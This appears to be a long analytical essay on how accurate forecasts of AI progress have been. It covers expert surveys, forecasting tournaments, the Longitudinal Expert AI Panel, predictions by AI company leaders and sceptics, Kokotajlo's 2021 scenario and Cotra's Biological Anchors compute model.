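The 2022 survey looks worse. Its respondents still put several of the same milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months, and AI had clearly passed at least one before the results came out. A reader who had been grading the milestones separately therefore thought the respondents' success in 2016 might have been luck. That is possible, because all 32 milestones depended on the same few years of AI research, and one unusually predictable period could have made the whole group of forecasts look good.

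### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The survey respondents worked quickly and alone. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a much slower procedure in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with many developments whose outcomes would be known sooner.

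The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the teams so that each group had to answer the other's objections. Finally, participants read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts one last time.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI's performance on well-known tests. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on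 what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised every time, but the experts gave these outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The groups' logarithmic scores would differ most on the olympiad question, because that rule heavily penalizes the superforecasters for giving only 2.3% to something that happened.

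The four results come from one period of rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones. The olympiad question also had the usual bias of questions with a deadline, because participants forecast the year AI would win gold, and only a win could settle that early. The three benchmark questions are better evidence because participants forecast the best score by a set date.

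### Why the experts did no better overall

Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The forecasts about climate technology help explain this. Participants forecast the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air:

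| Measure for 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured, million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI, which moved faster than almost anyone expected, and less accurate about climate technology, which moved more slowly. The experts may have been more accurate about AI because they understood the subject better. The climate results suggest another explanation, that people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI. The evidence is consistent with either explanation or both.

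Superforecasters may have the opposite habit. Most of them earned the title in tournaments about geopolitics, where things usually stay as they are and a forecaster does well by doubting dramatic news. Expecting little change can be effective in this tournament too, where individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The AI benchmark questions, by contrast, asked about scores that were changing quickly.

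The participants did have a large advantage over the public. The organisers also put the questions to a sample of educated people, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be at about the third percentile of participants. This comparison is a much better test than comparing experts with old science-fiction writers, because everyone forecast the same outcomes. But it doesn't show what produced the advantage, because the participants differed from the public in several ways at once: they knew more, had better forecasting records and spent months on the questions.

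Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, a much bigger gain than choosing experts over superforecasters or the reverse. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the extended trend. Experts forecasting energy costs had also failed to beat trend lines.

The organisers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on short-range questions and found no significant link between accuracy and estimates of catastrophe by 2100. Short-range accuracy therefore gave them almost no basis for deciding whom to believe on longer-range risks. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

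### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores from Hypermind, a platform whose forecasters compete for prizes. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was about 50%.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 and compared them with several others. The Metaculus crowd, mostly amateur volunteers, did best, narrowly ahead of Steinhardt. The AI experts from the persuasion tournament came next, again ahead of its superforecasters, and Hypermind's forecasters were furthest off. The comparison covered only two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, so the exact order may not mean much.

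### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament collected forecasts once, just before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. The same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025, after forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly questions.

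The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as respondents spent on Grace's survey. They usually gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so the organisers could see how uncertain they were. Their written explanations averaged 92 words, and a quarter were over 100 words, compared with nearly half of the superforecasters'.

Experts generally predicted faster progress than the public, and superforecasters were slightly more cautious than the experts. To check whether members of the public had answered carelessly, the organisers compared those who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't. Neither group systematically expected more progress. The experts were far more cautious than the heads of AI companies. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance that by 2030 the panel would describe AI progress as "rapid", and a 28% chance that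 it would say AI had hardly improved.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared some of its forecasts with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supplies most of the outcomes here:

| Forecast | Who made it | Median | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
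| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Public | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by 2030 | Experts | 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most panellists | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

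FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The METR time horizon measures the length of task an AI system can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The version here requires an 80% success rate.

The panel's forecasts of FrontierMath scores were among its least accurate. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030, a level that AI passed more than three years early. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. A crude rule based on that pattern would have done better than the panel, since FrontierMath came out in November 2024. Scores on such benchmarks rise partly because developers train their systems to do well on them, and sometimes because test questions leak into the training data. Forecasters predicting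 a score have to allow for this, even if the score then exaggerates the system's real ability.

The coding result needs more caution. The panel made its forecast between November 20 and December 20, 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader pointed out that the hard section contained only 15 problems, so each is worth nearly seven percentage points. The four leading models had previously solved one each, and three different ones between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was clearly too low, but solving four more problems was enough to raise the score from 7% to 33%.

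Todd also reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. The organisers had told panellists that the share in late 2024 was 2%, based on an early version of a study whose later version put it between 1.6% and 6.6%. If the midpoint of that range, 4.1%, is right, the panellists overestimated growth, expecting AI use to double when it grew by only about 40%, and their forecast was still too low because they had started from the wrong number.

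### How much can the panel's early results show?

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. A larger problem is that several of the questions were still open when he wrote in October 2026. A forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low before 2030, but not too high. Someone who checks early will therefore find mostly underestimates, just as someone who checks forecasts of fusion power before it exists will find only forecasts that gave too early a date.

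This bias matters less for the forecasts about the end of 2026, which had only two months left to run. AI had reached the panel's expected time horizon eight months early, and the two companies had passed the superforecasters' revenue figure five months early. Those results are hard to explain by the timing of the check alone.

The panel has also forecast outcomes that may depend much less on fast progress in the laboratory. The median expert expects AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030 and driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. These outcomes depend on power stations, regulators and customers as well as on what AI can do, and the forecasts could still turn out to be too high. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

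Panellists disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Some panellists were much closer than the median forecast. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters, for instance, expected a score of at least 60% on the coding test by 2030. In the Japanese surveys, too, a minority were closer than the median respondent, who did not expect a cloned sheep.

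The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the most accurate panellists and see what else they believe. Some of them may have been right by luck, so this will be more useful if the same people keep doing well on later questions. Checking that requires a repeated panel rather than a single survey.

### The clearest miss was mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. AI researchers have been asked several times when AI will solve problems of this kind, so mathematics is a good area for comparing their forecasts with events.

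Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for AI solving a major unsolved problem such as one of these was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations describing fluid flow always have smooth solutions, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. On this evidence, the survey's median was about 28 years too late.

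If respondents thought the chance was the same in every year, as Maria did for fusion power, their median of 2054 implies a chance of about 4% by September 2026. Events that unlikely do happen now and then, and one would not discredit a forecaster. But the same researchers' other dates have been moving earlier too, and AI has also progressed faster than the tournament's olympiad forecasts and the panel's FrontierMath forecasts predicted. It is much more likely that the experts misjudged the subject than that they were unlucky each time.

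More time and more recent evidence improved the forecasts only slightly. In 2025 the median expert on the longitudinal panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. If we again assume the same chance every year, 60% by 2040 implies about 6% or 7% by September 2026. The panel's question was also easier to satisfy, because it counted substantial help.

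Respondents in 2016 had been slightly closer in one respect, giving a 10% chance that within ten years AI would generate and prove theorems good enough for the top journals, although they didn't expect an even chance until 2066. Over the next eight years AI went from struggling with school algebra to doing well in competitions, but the typical researcher still thought that famous open problems were decades away. One reason may be that people saw a wide gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Todd had assumed this too, and it was reasonable before anyone had tested it.

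Moving every expert forecast 28 years earlier would be a mistake, because the researchers whose 2016 forecasts for mathematics were so late were too early on folding laundry, which they gave an even chance within five and a half years. Mathematical proofs are unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check many of them, so a system can practise on a huge number of problems and learn from its mistakes. Robots learn more slowly from handling real clothes. The survey's date of 2042 is for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, so it depends on the slowest tasks. Early success in mathematics is weak evidence of when machines will master those.

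## How accurate have informal forecasts of AI been?

Most of the AI forecasts that people argue about came from interviews, essays and blog posts, and few stated a probability. The older ones mainly concerned human-level AI, so nobody can score them unless they named a date that has passed. More recently, company leaders and commentators have made many forecasts about what AI would do within months or a few years. Leaders have usually predicted new AI capabilities somewhat too early and effects on jobs much too early. Some well-known sceptics badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. But people mostly remember the boldest remarks, so the usual tallies of right and wrong forecasts are poor evidence of how accurate informal forecasts are in general.

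### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, found 257 predictions about AI in literature published since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared those dates in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year, usually the midpoint if someone gave a range.

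Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions of AI as expert and 33 as non-expert. Predictions often differed by 50 years, but they clustered around dates 16 to 25 years after they were made. 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones fell in that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

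Predictions may cluster around 20 years away because such a date makes a researcher's work seem important, while critics have to wait most of a career to prove the researcher wrong. Another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, did not fit the data. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reports that the published data had no column for expertise. Another column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and exactly 62 entries in it were labeled "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken these to be the experts' predictions, and they accepted the correction. An AI researcher who used a model had therefore counted as a non-expert, while a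 journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil and four other people were in both groups.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data that leaves out duplicates, survey results and predictions that the same person repeated within ten years. This version has 65 predictions and groups the forecasters by what they worked on. The median years below come from AI Impacts' analysis of it, and the percentages come from an analysis that Armstrong added to Grace's correction.

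| Forecasters | Median year, predictions since 2000 | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though there were only six futurists and six "others" after 2000. People outside the field expected a much longer wait than AI researchers, and people working on AGI expected the shortest wait of any researchers. Forecasts still clustered around 20 years in every group except the last.

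Someone who always predicts AI "in about 20 years" will be wrong for decades and then right. In 1960, that meant about 1980. Predictions made in 2012 that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years were for 2028 to 2037, and could still prove accurate. If they do, the forecasters will have been right partly because of when they happened to be asked.

### Todd's rushed forecasts

Benjamin Todd's 2025 forecasts are easier to judge because they have numbers and ranges. He made them after joining the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that August, and he calls them rushed.

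| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Todd's median | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, annualised | $225 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

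His forecasts for both tests were higher than the panel's typical answers but still far too low. He also forecast the share of work in which people use AI. By his own count, three of his five forecasts fell inside his ranges. If those ranges ran from his 25th to his 75th percentile, as the panel's usually do, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of the five to fall inside. But the time-horizon and revenue forecasts still had two months to run when he counted, and he thought the revenue figure might prove too high.

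Todd blames two mistakes for most of his error. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misinterpreted small gains on hard tests. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because each is a doubling. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years, but a forecaster who assumes it will gain two points every six months will expect only 10%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he found his later forecasts more accurate.

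His forecast about mathematics was much less accurate. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027, and it did so in September 2026. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%.

Todd thinks almost everyone underestimated AI over these 18 months, but some forecasts were too high. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report, later found that her answers to a December 2024 survey about the year ahead had been somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection on LessWrong, includes an anonymous forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The best end-of-year score reported in the collection was 37.2%.

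Cotra's errors the year before were overestimates, but she seems to have underestimated AI progress in 2026. In mid-January she forecast the length of software task that AI could complete half the time, and by early March her figure already looked too low, as she explained in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

### Were company leaders only slightly early?

Todd thinks AI company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only by a little. He suggests treating a six-month forecast from them as six to 18 months.

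On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months", according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all code, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

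The six months ended in September 2025. A month later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) checked the claim, reading it generously as a forecast about Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, although the share had reached 90% on some teams. Amodei had told an interviewer that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this with "on many teams".

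Redwood Research expected the true figure to reach 90% nine to 15 months after the original remark, or by June 2026 at the latest. That month Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing "most of the code" at major AI companies. "Most" could mean 60% or 95%, so this doesn't show whether the forecast came true within 18 months. If Amodei meant code by all the world's programmers, his forecast was further off. The percentage also overstates the economic effect. Redwood's analyst guessed that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

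Amodei's longer forecasts have moved later. When Todd published *The case for AGI by 2030* in 2025, a reader objected that Amodei had predicted something much like AGI within two or three years, and 20 months later was still giving the same time frame. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". A two-year error can double the wait in a two-year forecast, though it hardly matters in a forecast about 2050.

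The same reader mentioned Elon Musk, who predicted fully self-driving Teslas nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. Extending the first prediction's timeframe from six months to 18 would still have left it years too early. In April 2024, Musk also forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, but it is still unknown by how much. Musk was looking about 20 months ahead, and tripling that, as Todd's rule would allow, gives a date in 2029.

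Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the most famous failed forecast about jobs. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States instead rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. AI Forecast Ledger uses the headcount to mark Hinton wrong. The headcount is a good test of his advice about training, but it is weak evidence about whether deep learning outperformed radiologists, since hospitals can need more radiologists even if a computer reads scans better. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) attributes a different prediction to him, that the profession would disappear within five years.

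In June 2026, Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. One was that hospitals ordered more scans when reading them became faster and cheaper. The other was that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and spent all day interpreting images. Hinton was a leading expert on neural networks, but his forecast depended just as much on how hospitals work, which was outside his expertise.

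Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar mistake about the economy. He expected software businesses to face upheaval soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. In August 2026 he admitted that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", because customers keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way (Asianet Newsable, *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*). The commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the forecast that AI would improve very quickly, which he considers clearly correct, from the forecast that it would transform the world, which hasn't happened yet. Todd's rule works reasonably well for forecasts of how quickly AI will improve, but nobody yet knows how much to add to forecasts of when it will transform the world.

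### What the sceptics said

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics. Todd recounts that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's prediction proved correct when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later.

Marcus remained doubtful even after an OpenAI model disproved, in May 2026, a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, he called the result impressive but urged readers to be sceptical. He also relayed the view of the computer scientist Cal Newport that such models are more like the design software architects use than like a smarter mathematician. Neither man gave a date or a probability, so their remarks can't be scored,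 but a reader who relied on them would have been poorly prepared for what happened over the next four months.

Accurate descriptions of the present can mislead in the same way. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI models could solve problems at about the level of a math contest. According to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026), that assessment was out of date by May. Litt was describing the models of the time and may well have been right about them.

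The sceptics have had successes too. *2025 in AI predictions* marks one of Marcus's forecasts for that year as correct and Amodei's forecast about code as false. In early 2026, Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that he had always considered predictions of imminent AGI "widely off the mark", and he was right about those that named 2025.

Sceptical forecasts are often harder to check than a date a chief executive gives in an interview, because people make them in private conversation and nobody writes them down. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed to start worrying once AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. He complains that when AI does something dramatic, people now insist that no one doubted it would and name a new feat that would impress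 them. This is only Aaronson's recollection, but it shows why forecasts need a written record.

### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, the scenario that Spicer graded, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote it as a story, asking what would most plausibly happen in 2022, then what would follow from that in 2023, and so on. Collier (2026) reviewed the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

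| What the essay described | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI companies earn back their training costs in 2023 amid growing hype | OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion by the end of 2023 |
| By 2025, developers care less about size and more about letting AIs work longer, in organised groups | Developers turned to models that reason at length and to teams of agents |
| AI assistants become useful in 2026, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Assistants arrived, and more than a billion people use AI |
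| The United States restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases by 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| Training on games such as Diplomacy produces capable agents in 2025 | Developers trained agents on coding, mathematics and web research |
| AI propaganda helps split the internet into separate political systems by 2026 | Nothing on that scale happened |

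Kokotajlo did best on how the technology would develop and worst on politics and the building of chip factories. The three science-fiction writers were also right more often about technology than about its social effects. Kokotajlo rejects the idea that he generally expects too much change outside the laboratory, because he underestimated how many people would use chatbots and correctly expected no effect on economic growth.

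His accuracy fell as he looked further ahead. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* grades 7 of his 9 predictions for 2022 as totally correct (78%), 5 of 10 for 2023 (50%) and 7 of 16 for 2024 (44%).

The essay is informal because it gives no probabilities, but it wasn't an offhand remark. Kokotajlo followed AI closely, had read Cotra's work on how quickly models were growing, and reasoned step by step about what people could do with a program that predicts text. He thinks he was lucky to get so many of the exact years right. Nobody asked other well-informed people in 2021 to forecast the same things, so it is unclear how much of the story would have surprised them.

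In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing the chip restrictions, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. Alexander had just worked with him on AI 2027, a later scenario, so he was not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also became famous largely because so much of it came true. If other people that year wrote detailed stories about 2026 that turned out to be wrong, hardly anyone has reason to look for them now.

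### Which forecasts people remember

AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and marked one of the five correct. That forecast was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Ledger credits it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky because he had bet on it. But a person can sensibly bet on an event they think unlikely if the other side thinks it even less likely, so the bet doesn't prove that he expected the medal.

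The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes only forecasts that have failed or are still open. One is the 1965 claim by Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. The examples are real, but the archive can't show how accurate AI forecasts are overall, because it leaves out the ones that came true.

This distortion can be large. Suppose a chief executive makes 90 modest forecasts, of which 63 come true, and 10 startling ones, of which one comes true. The executive's overall hit rate is 64%, but a critic who collects only the startling forecasts will report 10%, and an admirer who collects only the successes will report 100%.

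Older data give some idea of how selection affects forecast dates. AI Impacts compared predictions of human-level AI that people had volunteered publicly with survey answers from similar people. About half the surveys gave later dates than the public predictions, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. Overall, the survey dates were around a decade later. People may be more willing to publish a date if it is exciting.

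The early AI researchers who made public predictions seem to have been more optimistic than their colleagues. All six public predictions in the collection from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, and writers often quote them as proof that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the 1970s, the median answer was 50 years, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. That median is rough, because the survey seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years.

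Optimism can also influence who becomes an AI expert, since people who think AI is hopeless rarely choose to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that this could make a group's median date about two decades earlier, and that the preference for publishing early dates accounted for less than a decade. Surveying experts corrects only the publication bias, because the respondents are still people who chose the field.

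Company leaders have a further reason to bias their forecasts, because short timelines attract investors and staff. But their interests can change, so it would be a mistake to correct every leader's forecast in the same direction. Altman and Amodei both softened their warnings about job losses in spring 2026, while their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Decoder reported in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. They may have been responding to the evidence, since the predicted job losses had not appeared, and the timing alone can't show which motive mattered more.

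### How to draw a fair sample

To get a meaningful hit rate, a researcher would have to choose the speakers and the period before looking at any outcomes. They might take every public interview that the heads of the five largest AI companies gave in 2024, plus an equal number with prominent sceptics. Assistants would then copy out every checkable prediction, however dull, without looking up what happened. If there were too many to grade, the researcher would grade a random sample.

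The exact words of a forecast matter. For example, people often quote Amodei's twelve-month remark as a firm prediction, though he said only "may". The researcher would also need a rule for repeated promises, because counting Musk's remarks about self-driving cars once a year would give him ten failures for what is arguably one belief.

Forecasts should not be graded before their deadline. *How did Leo do?* (2026) called revenue the clearest miss in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He had forecast annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the figure so far was $60 billion. A reader objected that it was not yet April. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion between them, so the forecast counts as correct if it allows adding companies' revenues together.

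A few forecasters avoid most of these problems by publishing a fixed list of predictions and grading all of them. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, graded its ten predictions from the previous year as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The hit rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how the partial hits are counted. This count includes every failure, although the report's writers still choose what to predict.

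Open surveys remove that choice by giving everyone the same questions. Epoch AI analysed one about 2025, in which the median forecast was nearly right for FrontierMath and too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample of people with opinions about AI, but they gave every forecast before anyone knew which ones would be worth remembering.

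## Do elaborate models of AI timelines beat a rough guess?

Building a model of AI progress takes far more work than answering a survey or naming a year in an interview, but so far it hasn't produced clearly better dates. The most influential model, from 2020, put human-level AI about 20 years later than now seems likely. A newer one gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up in progress, and three months later its builders believed that speed-up had happened. The models have been more useful for working out why a forecast went wrong.

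### How Biological Anchors worked

Ajeya Cotra's report is 169 pages long, but its core is a short calculation of when developers would have enough computing power to train a human-level AI.

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs. Nobody knew how many a human-level system would take, so Cotra weighted several estimates based on biology, called biological anchors. These included the capacity of the human brain and all the computation that animals had performed over the course of evolution, more than 90% of it in nematode worms.

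The amount developers can use depends on how much they spend and how cheap computing gets. Better algorithms also let them do more with the same computer. Multiplying all this together gives "effective compute". If it grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the wait is

years = log(*R*/*C*) / log(*g*)

where *R* is the effective compute needed and *C* is the amount used today. Suppose human-level AI needs 10³⁵ FLOPs with the algorithms of 2020. Developers then have to close a gap of 10¹², a factor of a trillion.

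| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40 | 2060 |
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 4 times | 20 | 2040 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

A mistake about the computing requirement also matters less when computing grows faster. If human-level AI needs a thousand times more computing than Cotra thought, it arrives seven and a half years later if computing grows 2.5-fold a year, and about three years later if it grows 10.7-fold.

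Cotra used ranges instead of single numbers, so she got a probability for each year. The blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* gives her main results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### What held up and what failed

Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) and concluded that most of its assumptions had been right, including several he had found unintuitive. AI did improve mainly because companies built enormous data centres. Cotra came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres.

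Cotra's largest error was underestimating how quickly algorithms improve. Alexander relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her model's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI. Algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had assumed an improvement of about 30%. Total effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year.

In the simple calculation, the date depends heavily on the assumed gain from algorithms. Growth of 2.5-fold, which could consist of a 1.9-fold increase in computing and a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms, gives a date of about 2050. Raising only the gain from algorithms to 3-fold brings the date forward to 2036. Also raising the growth in computing to Epoch AI's figure of 3.6-fold brings it forward by only four more years.

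Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019, developers could match its performance with 44 times less computing, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower than on such a narrow task, so she assumed a longer halving time. Improving by 30% a year means halving about every 32 months, and improving threefold a year means halving about every eight.

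Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Progress is slower on easy tasks because researchers have already made most of the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet was easy by then compared with advancing the best AI systems, so Cotra had lowered a figure that was already too low.

Cotra's method counted the computing used to train a model, so it would also have missed much of the progress that came without larger training runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that no company had carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though they were very unsure. AI kept improving anyway, partly because developers let models reason for longer before answering.

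Nobody can score the report's median yet. But it is already possible to compare it with quicker forecasts of roughly the same thing:

| Forecast | When made | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Public predictions by AGI researchers | Since 2000 | 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 |
| Biological Anchors | 2020 | 2052 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2022 | 2059 |
| Cotra's revised personal forecast | 2022 | 2040 |
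| Davidson's extension of the model | 2023 | 2043 |

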